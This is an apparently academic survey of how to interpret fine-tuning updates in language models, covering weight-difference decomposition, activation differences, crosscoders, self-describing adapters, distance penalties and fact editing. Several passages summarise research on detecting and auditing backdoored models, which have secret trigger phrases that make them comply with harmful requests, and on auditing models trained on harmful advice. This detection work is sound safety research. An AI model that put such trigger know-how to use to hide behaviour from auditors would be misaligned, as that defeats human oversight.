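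Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested the decomposition of weight differences on larger language models. In each layer, they took the top 20 output directions from the matrices that write the results of attention and the feedforward network, and measured how closely a text's activations align with each direction. Their first test used models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret phrase. They recorded the normal range of alignment on ordinary chats and flagged anything outside it. In eight of nine settings, this method caught at least 93% of the replies to prompts with the phrase, with fewer than 1% false alarms. In the ninth, it caught 67%, which they attribute to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary chats. When they decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the originals, detection ranged from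 perfect to nearly random.

They also audited three public chat models. From a million transcripts, they picked the ten most and ten least aligned with each direction and had GPT-5.1 summarise them in at most ten words. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 of the directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, two in Llama 3.1 8B and one in OLMo 7B. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The audit therefore correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest user, but its counts for OLMo and Llama differed by only one direction despite the large gap in their emoji use.

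OLMo's training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check them too. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the data and produced three directions, while political content made up 1.7 to 3.7% and produced none. They suggest that the presence of data may not be enough to change behaviour, and they recommend testing behaviour directly. The summaries depend on the transcripts, so an audit can't reveal a backdoor if no transcript contains the trigger.

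A distance penalty may simplify the decomposition, depending on the penalty. The nuclear norm penalty removes whole pieces, leaving fewer to label. An L1 penalty on single weights means fewer weights change, but it doesn't necessarily leave fewer pieces, since a matrix that is nonzero only on its diagonal can have full rank. If the task loss is equally curved in every direction, L2-SP shrinks all the pieces by the same factor without changing their directions.

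An update with fewer pieces can also be misleading. With the loss ½‖ΔW − ΔW_ideal‖² and λ = 0.7, the nuclear norm penalty reduces the two sizes in the example from 1.26 and 0.63 to 0.56 and 0. The remaining piece is easy to label, but the update is simpler because the model no longer distinguishes the two habits. It now favours cities and surnames equally, whichever question the user asks.

An experimenter can use principal angles to check which directions persist as λ changes. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses them to compare updates. If the columns of V_A and V_B are the top k input directions of two updates, the singular values of V_AᵀV_B are the cosines of the angles. An angle near 0° means the updates share a direction, and one near 90° means a direction in one is nearly absent from the other. Mixing the directions within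 either set doesn't change the angles, so the comparison works even when individual directions have no clear meaning.

### Average differences in activations

The weights affect behaviour only through the activations, so one can also compare those directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the same text through the original and fine-tuned models and compute

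δ_j = h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(original)

where h_j is the activation vector in the middle layer at token position j. They average this difference over 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, separately for each of the first five positions. The text has nothing to do with the fine-tuning data.

The average is read in two main ways. Patchscope inserts it into a prompt made of repeated words and records which word the model predicts next. Steering adds it to the activations at every position while the fine-tuned model answers an unrelated request. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope gave words such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". With steering, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for growth stocks.

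Minder and colleagues studied 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice about baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice, and six had learned a game of hinting at a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. A GPT-5 agent then tried to identify the purpose of each model's training. It identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases when it had the activation results and could try five prompts on the original and fine-tuned models. It succeeded in 82% of cases with the activation results alone, while an agent without them succeeded in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

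A score of only 2 out of 5 counted as identifying the broad purpose, which for a false-fact model meant naming the topic. A score of 4 required specific details. The agent with activation results and five prompts scored at least 4 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent with only the 50 prompts. The method is therefore much better at revealing what the training was about than exactly what the model learned.

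Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cake baking all the time. To test this, they set the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference to the original model's value and left all other directions unchanged. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, so the shift had helped with the training task. On ordinary text, the loss fell for Qwen and Llama, which means the shift had been harmful there. For Gemma it rose slightly, but by about as much as when they replaced activations along unrelated directions.

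They then added web text to the 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding even 4,000 samples weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 no agent averaged more than 2 points. In the Llama model, however, the smallest addition also weakened the false facts. In the models trained on harmful advice, adding unrelated chats made the traces fainter, but the harmful behaviour persisted. A faint trace therefore doesn't mean fine-tuning had little effect on behaviour. Ordinary chat tuning, which uses much more varied data, left little or no detectable trace.

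None of these experiments used a weight-distance penalty, and the nearest comparisons don't isolate the effect of distance. The traces were readable after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and slightly stronger after full fine-tuning, but LoRA limits the rank of the update rather than its distance from the original weights. Training on fewer documents weakened the traces, but it also made the model learn the false facts less strongly.

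In the earlier linearised example with two university questions, the penalty mostly preserved the change that both questions shared and held back more of the change that distinguished them. All the documents share a constant shift towards cake baking, which suggests that the penalty should keep most of that shift and remove more of what separates one false fact from another. The topic would then stay easy to read, but the details would be harder to read. Shrinking the shift wouldn't hide it, because Patchscope and steering both rescale the average difference.

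If so, a weight-distance penalty would preserve the part of the change that Minder and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Mixing in web text works more like a functional penalty, because the training loss then rises whenever the shift makes the model worse at predicting unrelated text.

### Shared feature dictionaries

An average difference gives only one direction at each position, although fine-tuning may have changed many things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks each activation vector down into a longer list of features. It learns a dictionary of directions d_i, one per feature, and approximates the vector as Σ f_i d_i, where f_i is the strength of feature i on that token. Most strengths are zero. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a single strength on each token but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If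 a feature's direction in the original model is zero, fine-tuning apparently created that feature.

Researchers who trained a crosscoder on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version found thousands of these "chat-only" features. Most looked like noise, and most turned out to be present in both models. They were mislabelled because of the L1 penalty that keeps the number of active features low, which can shrink a feature's direction in the original model to exactly zero when the feature is merely weaker there. An L1 penalty on movement similarly returns a weight to its starting value when changing it is only slightly useful.

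The L1 penalty also lets the crosscoder split one concept into two features. The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the total length of its two directions, so a shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds 2 per unit of strength. The total is the same if the crosscoder instead learns one feature for the original model and another for the chat model, each with one direction of length 1. The penalty therefore doesn't steer the crosscoder towards the single shared feature, even when that is the correct description.

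To detect these errors, the researchers measured how much each feature helps to reconstruct each model's activations. The ratio of the original model's value to the chat model's is near 0 for a feature that really is specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. They then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the most important features. Under this rule, a split concept uses up two places instead of one. The false chat-only features disappeared, and the remaining chat-only features included ones for refusals, false statements by the user and personal questions about the model's experiences.

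A crosscoder still favours shared features, because each one helps to reconstruct both models, so the same researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences alone. They added each method's reconstruction of the difference to the original model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. The crosscoder's reconstruction reduced the divergence by 60%, and adding the part of the difference it had failed to reconstruct also reduced it by 60%. For the autoencoder trained on differences, the figures were 88% and 30%.

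A weight-distance penalty might make a crosscoder's results less clear. A small update mostly reuses existing features, so there would be few new ones to find, and weak ones would be less likely to get a place in a shared dictionary. An autoencoder trained on the differences between the models should work better, because it doesn't have to represent what they have in common. A crosscoder can also label an old feature as specific to the fine-tuned model if it becomes active in new contexts, so such a label wouldn't prove that the model had learned a new concept. The experiments with these methods compared two existing models and didn't vary a distance penalty.

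### Training a model to describe its own update

Diff Interpretation Tuning, a method from Goel and colleagues, describes in words what fine-tuning changed in a model. They first fine-tune many models in known ways. They then train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these models, makes the model correctly answer a fixed question about its fine-tuning. If the adapter has learned a general method, it should also work on models it wasn't trained on.

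For their first test, they created 4,760 rank-one updates. Each makes the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt begins with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100 by asking what topic the model had learned about. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter. Without it, the fine-tuned model scored 1.21 on the same question. Another language model, which guessed the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when an invisible character replaced the secret code, although it had never seen that trigger in training.

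In a second test, each model learned from 100 invented news stories based on the same headline, and the adapter had to recover the headline, which the model had never seen. The adapter scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B.

The adapters failed outside the task they were trained for. For Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, close to the result without an adapter. When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 codes right in any of five models. They speculate that it may be inherently harder to work backwards from a learned detector to the input that triggers it than to report the resulting behaviour.

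A correct answer also reveals less about the mechanism than a decomposition does. Goel and colleagues don't know whether the adapter works mainly by interpreting the weights or the activations, and they acknowledge that it may interfere with the update it describes. For an unfamiliar model, a fluent answer may be wrong, so the experimenter should treat it as a hypothesis to test against the model's behaviour.

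Goel and colleagues' adapters reported only behaviours that the researchers had deliberately trained into the models. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects of fine-tuning. They collected 213 public fine-tuned models and used 1,523 prompts to measure how fine-tuning had changed each model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to report these changes in 13 categories, such as violence. The adapters generalised to new models and new categories. A version that handles the outputs of the original weights and of the update separately generally did better than an ordinary LoRA adapter. This version needs the update to be a separate module, as in LoRA, so it can't be applied directly to a fully fine-tuned model.

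The form of the update may matter for these methods. Goel and colleagues' adapter, trained only on rank-one updates, also worked well on higher-rank LoRA updates. On fully fine-tuned models, it remained accurate for Gemma3-4B but did worse for Qwen3-4B. These tests varied the rank and not λ, so they don't show what a distance penalty would do. A penalised update might also be harder for the adapter simply because it is smaller than the updates in the adapter's training set. A fair test would train the adapter on updates from the whole range of penalty strengths.

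### How to test whether a penalty improves readability

None of these studies fine-tuned a model on the same task at several penalty strengths and compared how readable the updates were. Training on the false facts about baking would be a suitable task, because the experimenter knows exactly what the model should have learned. The experiment would include an unpenalised run and runs at several values of λ, with a few random seeds for each. It would use both L2-SP and the nuclear norm penalty, since they should affect the decomposition differently.

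The models being compared have to have learned the facts equally well. Otherwise, a fainter trace at high λ could just mean that the model learned less, as happened when Minder and colleagues used fewer documents. The simplest solution is to use only penalty strengths that leave accuracy on held-out questions about the facts unchanged. For stronger penalties, the experimenter could save the unpenalised model at intervals during training and compare the penalised model with the saved version that has the same accuracy. But stopping training early also keeps a model close to its starting weights, so the experimenter would need to report how far each model moved from them.

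Each method needs its own score. For the SVD, the experimenter could count how many directions it takes to reproduce the behaviour, then label those directions using one set of texts and test whether the labels predict which other texts align with them. For activation differences, the score could be how much better an agent with the results guesses about the training than an agent that can only talk to the models. That comparison is needed because a penalty might also change how easy it is to infer a model's training from conversation. For feature dictionaries, the score could be the share of the KL gap closed by correctly labelled features, and for Diff Interpretation Tuning, it could be the accuracy of the descriptions. The people or models assigning the scores shouldn't know λ.

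If a stronger penalty reduces the number of directions but the labels predict new texts no better, the update is smaller without being easier to interpret. If agents can still name the topic but miss more of the false facts, that would support the prediction from the linearised regime. If the labels become more accurate, the experimenter should check whether they also apply to the unpenalised model. This can be done by measuring the principal angles between the penalised and unpenalised updates and testing the labels on the unpenalised model's activations.

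## What the constraint costs and gains in learning and transfer

Researchers use "generalisation" for several abilities, and a distance penalty can improve one while harming another. The university model generalises to new examples if it gives the right city for universities missing from the training set. It generalises to shifted inputs if it still does so when the questions look unlike the training data, for instance because they contain typing errors. It generalises to new wordings if it can use a fact from training to answer a differently phrased question. Suppose the training data include the new fact that a college has moved from Boston to Lowell, but only as the answer to "Where is the college?" The model should then also answer "Lowell" to "In which city would I find the college?"

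Most of the evidence about new examples and shifted inputs comes from image models. The evidence about new wordings comes from model editing, which changes individual facts in a language model by changing its weights.

### How closeness can reduce overfitting

A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples that don't hold for new ones. Large networks have enough freedom to fit even random labels, and limiting how far the weights can move reduces that freedom. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* expresses this as a bound on the loss for new examples. Suppose the weights of each layer j have size at most B_j and stay within distance D_j of their starting values. With probability at least 1 − ε, the expected loss is no more than

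training loss + 4cρC√(log(2d)/n) · Σ(D_j/B_j) · Π(2B_j) + 3√(log(2/ε)/(2n))

Here n is the number of training examples, c the number of classes, d the number of inputs and C the largest value an input can take. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and ρ is the maximum rate at which it can change with the outputs. The sum and the product run over the layers.

The middle term reflects how well networks within these limits could fit labels assigned by coin toss. In the proof, each layer's weights are their starting values plus a movement. The starting values don't depend on the coin tosses, so on average they fit the random labels no better than chance, and only the movement adds to the term. If the weights can't move, the middle term is zero, leaving only the uncertainty of testing one fixed model on n examples. Halving every distance halves the term, while doubling the number of examples reduces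 it by only 29%.

This is a reason to prefer small distances, but the bound is far too loose to predict performance. One example is a ten-layer network with B_j = 1 and D_j = 0.01 in every layer, two classes, 1,000 inputs, C = ρ = 1 and 10,000 training examples. The product alone is 1,024 and the middle term is about 23, although the loss can't exceed 1. The paper computes its bounds for a small network trained on handwritten digits and says they are too loose to guarantee performance or to choose between models.

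The bound also doesn't limit the training loss, which will be high if the network can't move far enough from its starting weights to learn the task. It covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, not shifted inputs. It also assumes that the starting weights are independent of the fine-tuning data, which may be false for a language model whose pretraining text included that data.

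### Accuracy on the trained task

Li and colleagues (2018) compared L2-SP with ordinary weight decay on image networks. L2-SP raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds. On Caltech 256, a collection of images of everyday objects, the gain was 2.0 percentage points with 30 training images per category and 1.1 points with 60, so the penalty helped more with less training data.

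Part of the gain may come from removing weight decay's pull towards zero. The main comparison can't rule this out, because it includes no runs without a penalty on the pretrained layers. Li and colleagues report such runs only in a sweep of penalty strengths on dog breeds. That result also needs caution, because the dog-breed dataset overlaps with ImageNet, the pretraining data, so the pretrained network may already have trained on some of the test images. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* leaves the dataset out because of this overlap.

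The L1 and group-lasso variants, which are more useful for localisation, learned less well. With one combination of pretraining data and task, they did worse than ordinary weight decay, although Li and colleagues claim in their introduction that every variant has an advantage. They attribute the weaker results to the optimiser, because gradient descent handles a penalty poorly when its slope jumps at the starting point. They tried an update rule designed for such penalties, got poor results, and instead used a smoothed version, which was still somewhat unstable. So if an L1 run learns less than an L2 run, an experimenter can't conclude that the task needs many weights to change.

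L2-SP also preserved much more of the networks' original ability than weight decay did. Li and colleagues put the original classification layer back on the fine-tuned networks and tested them on their pretraining task. Accuracy had dropped by 14 to 24 points after fine-tuning with weight decay, but by only 4 to 5 points with L2-SP. The Fisher-weighted penalty reduced the drop by up to another 0.6 points. Units also mostly kept their roles under L2-SP. In the deepest layers, a unit's original activation explained about 60% of the variation in its activation after fine-tuning with L2-SP, and much less after weight decay. An interpretation of a unit in the original model is therefore more likely to hold after fine-tuning with L2-SP than with weight decay.

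*Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) compared penalties with hard limits on distance. The results below are for a ResNet-101 network, and the last column is the unweighted mean over the seven datasets.

| Method | Aircraft | Pets | Mean of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special regularisation | 51.8% | 84.2% | 71.4% |
| Penalty on squared distance (L2-SP) | 60.2% | 86.2% | 77.1% |
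| Limit on Euclidean distance | 69.6% | 90.5% | 79.8% |
| Penalty on largest row sum | 58.5% | 84.2% | 73.7% |
| Limit on largest row sum | 72.0% | 89.2% | 80.9% |
| Penalty on change in features (DELTA) | 60.4% | 88.1% | 77.6% |
| Label smoothing | 60.9% | 90.5% | 78.1% |

For both measures of distance, setting a limit beat adding a penalty on six of the seven datasets. DELTA, a functional penalty, did about as well as L2-SP. These figures measure performance only on the new tasks, so they don't show which of the two better preserves a model's other abilities.

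Label smoothing, which trains a network to give slightly less certain answers, does not use the starting weights, yet it scored one point higher on average than L2-SP. Many kinds of regularisation help when data are scarce, so better accuracy under a distance penalty is weak evidence that distance was the problem.

The paper also varied the limits around their best values on the pet photographs. Very tight limits left the network unable to learn the task, and loose ones let it overfit. Very loose limits did only slightly worse than the best ones, probably because training stopped before the weights had moved as far as the limits allowed.

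### Accuracy when the inputs shift

Tian and colleagues' 2024 method, selective projection decay, pulls a layer back towards its starting weights only when moving that way would also lower the task loss. To test it, they fine-tuned CLIP on one style of picture at a time, such as photographs or paintings, and evaluated the model on that style and five others.

L2-SP reduced the distance from the starting weights for all six styles, but its average accuracy on the untrained styles was between 2.0 points lower and 1.5 points higher than with no such penalty. Selective projection decay raised that average by 4 to 12 points. It also raised accuracy on the trained style, except for quick doodles, where accuracy fell from 68.7% to 66.8%. (For the model trained on paintings, the paper reports an average of 36.9% on the five other styles, but its figures for those styles average 39.6%.)

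Tian and colleagues attribute the gains to the smaller distance. In their runs on clip art at different strengths of selective decay, the correlation between distance and accuracy on other styles was −0.96. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because in the same experiments two models at a distance of 0.34 scored differently on the other styles. The selective model scored 45.3%, while the L2-SP model scored 41.1%, about the same as the 41.3% with no penalty. The two models had moved equally far in total but presumably in different layers or directions.

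On ImageNet, fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy from 67.7% to 83.7%, while its accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult photographs fell from 30.6% to 21.4%. L2-SP didn't prevent the drop (20.6%), and selective decay recovered less than half of it (25.4%). Over four shifted versions of ImageNet, selective decay averaged 50.1% and L2-SP 46.1%. The paper's reported 8.8% improvement is relative; the absolute gain is about 4 points.

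A simpler method, WiSE-FT, did better still on those four sets, averaging 55.6%, but it lost 2.7 points on ImageNet itself. It fine-tunes without a distance penalty and then moves the weights part of the way back, to θ0 + aΔ with a between 0 and 1. This shrinks every part of the update by the same proportion, so it does not separate the necessary movement from the rest.

L2-SP sometimes helps under shift. In a task that involved outlining objects in pictures, it raised the overlap score from 66.0 to 73.5 on clean images and from 44.0 to 56.7 on images with added fog, blur, noise or brightness. Selective decay reached 74.3 and 60.1. Tian and colleagues point out that any such gain depends on how well the original model already handled the shifted inputs. Staying close to θ0 preserves only the abilities θ0 already had. For example, CLIP was poor at recognising doodles, and it stayed poor at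 this after training on other styles with every method.

The results for language models are narrower. With LoRA, selective decay raised LLaMA-7B's average score on eight common-sense tests from 74.7% to 77.8%, but the training data came from the same eight benchmarks and the comparison figure came from an earlier paper. PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, improved from 86.3% to 87.4% on the trained dataset and from 78.9% to 79.5% on a version with reworded questions, so the constraint evidently didn't make it more dependent on particular wordings. However, PaliGemma had learned a general skill from a large dataset, which differs from learning one fact from one sentence.

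### Carrying an edited fact over to new wordings

In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned language models to replace some learned facts and keep the rest. They limited how far the weights could move, reasoning that a small movement should only slightly change the loss on the facts they wanted to keep. Limiting the rise in that loss directly would have been ideal, but checking all those facts throughout training takes a lot of computation. In their preferred version, no weight may move more than δ from its starting value.

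One experiment changed 32 facts in BERT-Base, which had 50.5% accuracy on all the facts beforehand. Fine-tuning the last block of layers with no limit gave 82.5% accuracy on the changed facts and 1.1% on the others. With the limit, the figures were 77.8% and 43.4%. The limit protected the other facts less as the number of edits grew. With 512 changed facts, fine-tuning the best single block tested left only 21.1% accuracy on the others, and mixing unchanged facts into the training batches didn't improve the results for that block.

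*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used the same kind of limit in a baseline called FT+L and scored reworded prompts separately. Each edit gives the model one false statement, for example that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The score for the edited prompt is the percentage of cases in which the model then assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. The paraphrase score is the same percentage for reworded prompts. The score for neighbouring facts is how often the true answer still has the higher probability for similar subjects, such as another physicist.

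| Model | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, free fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, FT+L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, free fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, FT+L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |

The limit preserved most of the neighbouring facts, but the edit carried over to only about half of the paraphrases. After the Curie edit with FT+L, GPT-2 XL wrote in one passage that Curie had worked on vaccines and in another that he had discovered radium. The comparison between free fine-tuning and FT+L is cleaner for GPT-2 XL, where they edited adjacent layers (1 and 0, respectively), than for GPT-J, where they edited layers 21 and 0.

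The tangent kernel suggests why the two scores move in opposite directions. Suppose the original model favours the true answer by 4 units of log-odds on every prompt, and an edit shifts a paraphrase by 60% as much as the edited prompt and a neighbouring fact by 50% as much. A shift of 6 on the edited prompt changes its answer, but the paraphrase moves by only 3.6 and keeps the old answer. A shift of 10 moves the paraphrase by 6 and the neighbouring fact by 5, which changes both answers. Only shifts between about 6.7 and 8 change the answer to the paraphrase without changing the neighbouring fact. A penalty controls the size of the edit but can't do much to separate two prompts that the original model responds to so similarly.

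Zhu and colleagues trained the model on several statements of most facts and tested it with a question it hadn't seen, so their 77.8% measures transfer to a new wording. The distance limit lowered accuracy by only about five points. The tasks and models differ from those in the 2022 experiments, but the contrast suggests that a distance limit harms performance on paraphrases mainly when the model learns a fact from a single sentence.

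The measure of distance may matter too. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduces ROME, an editing method that scored 96.4 on paraphrases and 75.4 on neighbouring facts in GPT-2 XL. ROME makes a rank-one change to one matrix so that it produces the new answer while altering the matrix's outputs as little as possible on activations from Wikipedia text. This works like a functional penalty within a single layer. ROME also edits a different layer and prepares each edit with many random contexts, so the distance measure may not explain all of its advantage.

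A limit on how far any single weight can move would be a poor choice for localisation, because it still allows every weight to move. The limit for GPT-2 XL was 0.0005, the same as the learning rate, and Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by about that much.

In 2025, Yang, Tang and colleagues tested the same baseline in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, making 1,000 edits to each of three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Under the usual procedure, which trains each fact until the model has learned it before starting the next, the baseline succeeded on at most 0.1% of the edits. Yang and colleagues attribute this failure to the baseline's loss, which covers only the last token of each answer, so the result is weak evidence about the distance limit. Another fine-tuning baseline's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 75.3% to 99.7% when they trained on all the facts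 together over several passes.

They also fine-tuned one layer, or one part of a layer, at a time. Training nearly any part of any layer produced the edits, so success on the edited prompts is almost no evidence of where a fact has to go. Training whole layers generalised better to paraphrases, while training single matrices preserved general abilities better. Early layers were best for paraphrases and later ones for general abilities. Restricting which weights can change involves much the same trade-off as restricting how far they change.

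### Choosing the penalty strength

Most of these experiments used the strength that performed best on validation data. Zhu and colleagues chose δ to maximise the average of the accuracies on changed and unchanged facts. A study of mechanisms aims instead to find how small the update can become before the behaviour fails. The best-performing λ may be well below the λ at which that happens.

The experimenter should train at a range of penalty strengths, λ, each several times the last, and plot task performance against the measured size of the update. Plotting against λ would be misleading, because the same λ can allow different distances depending on the optimiser, the length of training and the scale of the weights. Tian and colleagues ran such a sweep with L2-SP on clip art.

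| λ | Distance | Clip art | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 79.9% | 41.3% |
| 0.0003 | 0.46 | 79.3% | 40.5% |
| 0.0006 | 0.39 | 79.3% | 41.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| 0.003 | 0.24 | 76.6% | 40.5% |
| 0.006 | 0.18 | 73.8% | 39.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7% | 37.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3% | 14.9% |

Reducing the distance by a third, from 0.59 to 0.39, had almost no effect on accuracy. Accuracy then fell at an increasing rate and collapsed between 0.14 and 0.03. Because the curve has no sharp corner, the smallest sufficient update depends on how much accuracy the model must keep. To keep 99% of its unpenalised accuracy, the strongest acceptable penalty in the table is λ = 0.0006, with a distance of 0.39. To keep 95%, it is λ = 0.003, with a distance of 0.24. The experimenter should fix this threshold before looking at which layers moved, and should check whether the same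 layers stand out on both sides of it. Repeating each run with several seeds shows how much of the variation is noise. The scores on other styles rise and fall by about a point with no clear pattern until λ reaches 0.006.

When comparing two penalties, or two sets of trainable weights, the experimenter should match the models by performance, not λ. Otherwise a method may seem to preserve the model's other abilities only because the model learned little or nothing. When Yang and colleagues tested editing methods on Llama 3, RoseLoRA kept the model's general abilities at about 57%, while unconstrained fine-tuning let them fall to between 28% and 39%. But RoseLoRA had made no more than 1% of the edits.

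Zhu and colleagues varied δ when fine-tuning a version of BERT that has a separate memory for facts, then compared runs with similar accuracy on the changed facts. At 75% accuracy on those facts, training all the weights lowered accuracy on the other facts by 7.0 points, whereas training only the weights outside the transformer, which include those linking it to the memory, lowered it by 3.0. Because both models had learned the changes equally well by this measure, the difference reflects which weights were free to move.

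Matching penalised and unpenalised models on training-prompt accuracy isn't enough. On GPT-2 XL, free fine-tuning and FT+L score 100.0 and 99.1 on the edited prompts, but 87.9 and 48.7 on paraphrases. An experimenter who compared these two updates would be comparing a fact the model can use in many contexts with one tied largely to a single sentence, and might conclude from the difference that the penalty had made the mechanism simpler. For the university model, the match should also cover reworded questions and universities missing from the training set, at every λ. If no penalised run reaches the unpenalised model's score on the reworded questions, the smaller update hasn't reproduced the whole behaviour.

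## Why a small update can still change behaviour elsewhere

Keeping an update small doesn't control which other behaviours change along with the trained one. Suppose a model has two weights, its output on an input (x₁, x₂) is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and training has to raise the output on (1, 1) by 1. Any update whose two entries add up to 1 will do this. The shortest is (0.5, 0.5), which also raises the output on (1, 0) by 0.5, although that input isn't in the training data. The update (0, 1) doesn't change the output on (1, 0), but its length is 1 instead of 0.71.

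With a penalty on the size of the update, the loss becomes ½(error)² + (λ/2)‖Δ‖². When λ = 0.5, the update that minimises this loss is Δ = (0.4, 0.4). It raises the output on (1, 1) by 0.8 and the output on (1, 0) by 0.4, so the intended change and the spillover are both 20% smaller than without the penalty. Whatever the penalty strength, both shrink by the same proportion, because the penalty only changes how far the weights move in the direction (1, 1).

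The penalty can help when training would otherwise end farther from the original weights. An update of (0.9, 0.1) would fit the training input but change the output on the input (1, 0) by 0.9, and a slight penalty would reduce that change to about 0.5. But if training would otherwise produce the update (0.1, 0.9), the same penalty would increase the change from 0.1 to about 0.5. An L1 penalty is the same for the updates (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the first changes the output on the input (1, 0) by 1 and the second doesn't change it at all.

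An experimenter who knows which input to protect can add it to the training data, with its original output as the target. Without a penalty, the only update that fits both examples is (0, 1), which leaves the protected output unchanged. With λ = 0.5, the update becomes about (0.18, 0.55), and the output on (1, 0) rises by 0.18. As with the two university questions earlier, separating the outputs takes more movement, so the penalty partly undoes the effect of the extra example. Emergent misalignment involves a similar choice between a narrow and a general solution.

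Some side effect is unavoidable in this model. The output on (1, 1) is always the sum of the outputs on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so those two outputs must change by 1 in total. The experimenter can only influence how that change is divided between them.

### A lower bound on spillover

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to nonlinear models. It defines the fine-tuning tangent space as the set of all weighted sums of the gradients of the model's outputs on the training examples. A small update moves the weights in a direction within this space. In the two-weight example, the space is the line through the origin and (1, 1).

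They then choose an evaluation distribution, such as a set of prompts whose answers shouldn't change, and define

K_eval = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

over its inputs. For a small update, ΔᵀK_evalΔ is the mean squared change in the outputs on those inputs. The tangent-space overlap γ is given by

γ² = smallest value of vᵀK_eval v / ‖v‖²

over all directions v in the tangent space. It measures how much the evaluation outputs must change, at the very least, for each unit of movement within that space.

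Let r list the changes in output that the training examples require, and let σ be the most that those outputs can change per unit of movement. An update that fits the examples must then have a length of at least about ‖r‖/σ. Since each unit of length changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ,

mean squared change on the evaluation inputs ≥ c · γ²‖r‖²/σ²

where the constant c allows for the errors that nonlinearity introduces. In the two-weight example, γ² = 0.5, ‖r‖ = 1 and σ² = 2. With c = 1, the bound is 0.25, which is exactly the square of the 0.5 by which the output on (1, 0) changed.

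This proof depends on the small movement that people usually find reassuring. If the weights stay near θ0, the update can't leave the tangent space by much, so it can't avoid the directions that also affect the evaluation inputs. The theorem covers gradient descent without a penalty, run until it fits the examples. But in the linearised regime, an L2 penalty keeps the update in the same space, so the reasoning still applies if r lists the changes that training actually achieved. For the penalised update (0.4, 0.4), this gives 0.16, which is again exact.

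The proof also assumes squared error, linearly independent gradients on the training examples, and gradients that change slowly near θ0. The initial errors have to be small enough for the weights to stay in that region. The proof doesn't require a particular architecture or an infinitely wide network. Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy and Adam, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly, though Awasthi and colleagues expect the argument to extend to other training algorithms that behave similarly.

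The bound weakens as the training set grows, because γ depends on the least disruptive direction in the tangent space, and each new example can add directions. Suppose we also train the two-weight model to raise its output on (0, 1) by 0.5. The tangent space now includes the direction (0, 1), which has no effect on the evaluation input (1, 0), so γ and the bound are both zero. But the only update that fits both examples is still (0.5, 0.5), which changes the output on (1, 0) by 0.5. A bound of zero is therefore not evidence that there is no spillover.

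For a model that chooses among 50,000 tokens, even 100 one-token answers could contribute 5 million directions. The bound exceeds zero only if every one of those directions affects the evaluation inputs, so the theorem is most informative about edits that use very few examples and outputs.

### Less movement with the spillover still present

Awasthi and colleagues tested their account on three small models: a linear model, a two-layer ReLU network, and a single attention layer followed by a small network. They created two groups of inputs, A and B, each lying near a six-dimensional subspace, and varied how many of the six directions the groups shared. They pretrained each model on both groups, changed the target outputs for a few inputs from A, fine-tuned the model on those inputs, and measured the mean squared change on B. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the linear model's change on B rose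 from 0.0026 when the groups shared no directions to 0.156 when they shared all six. In the attention model, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.149.

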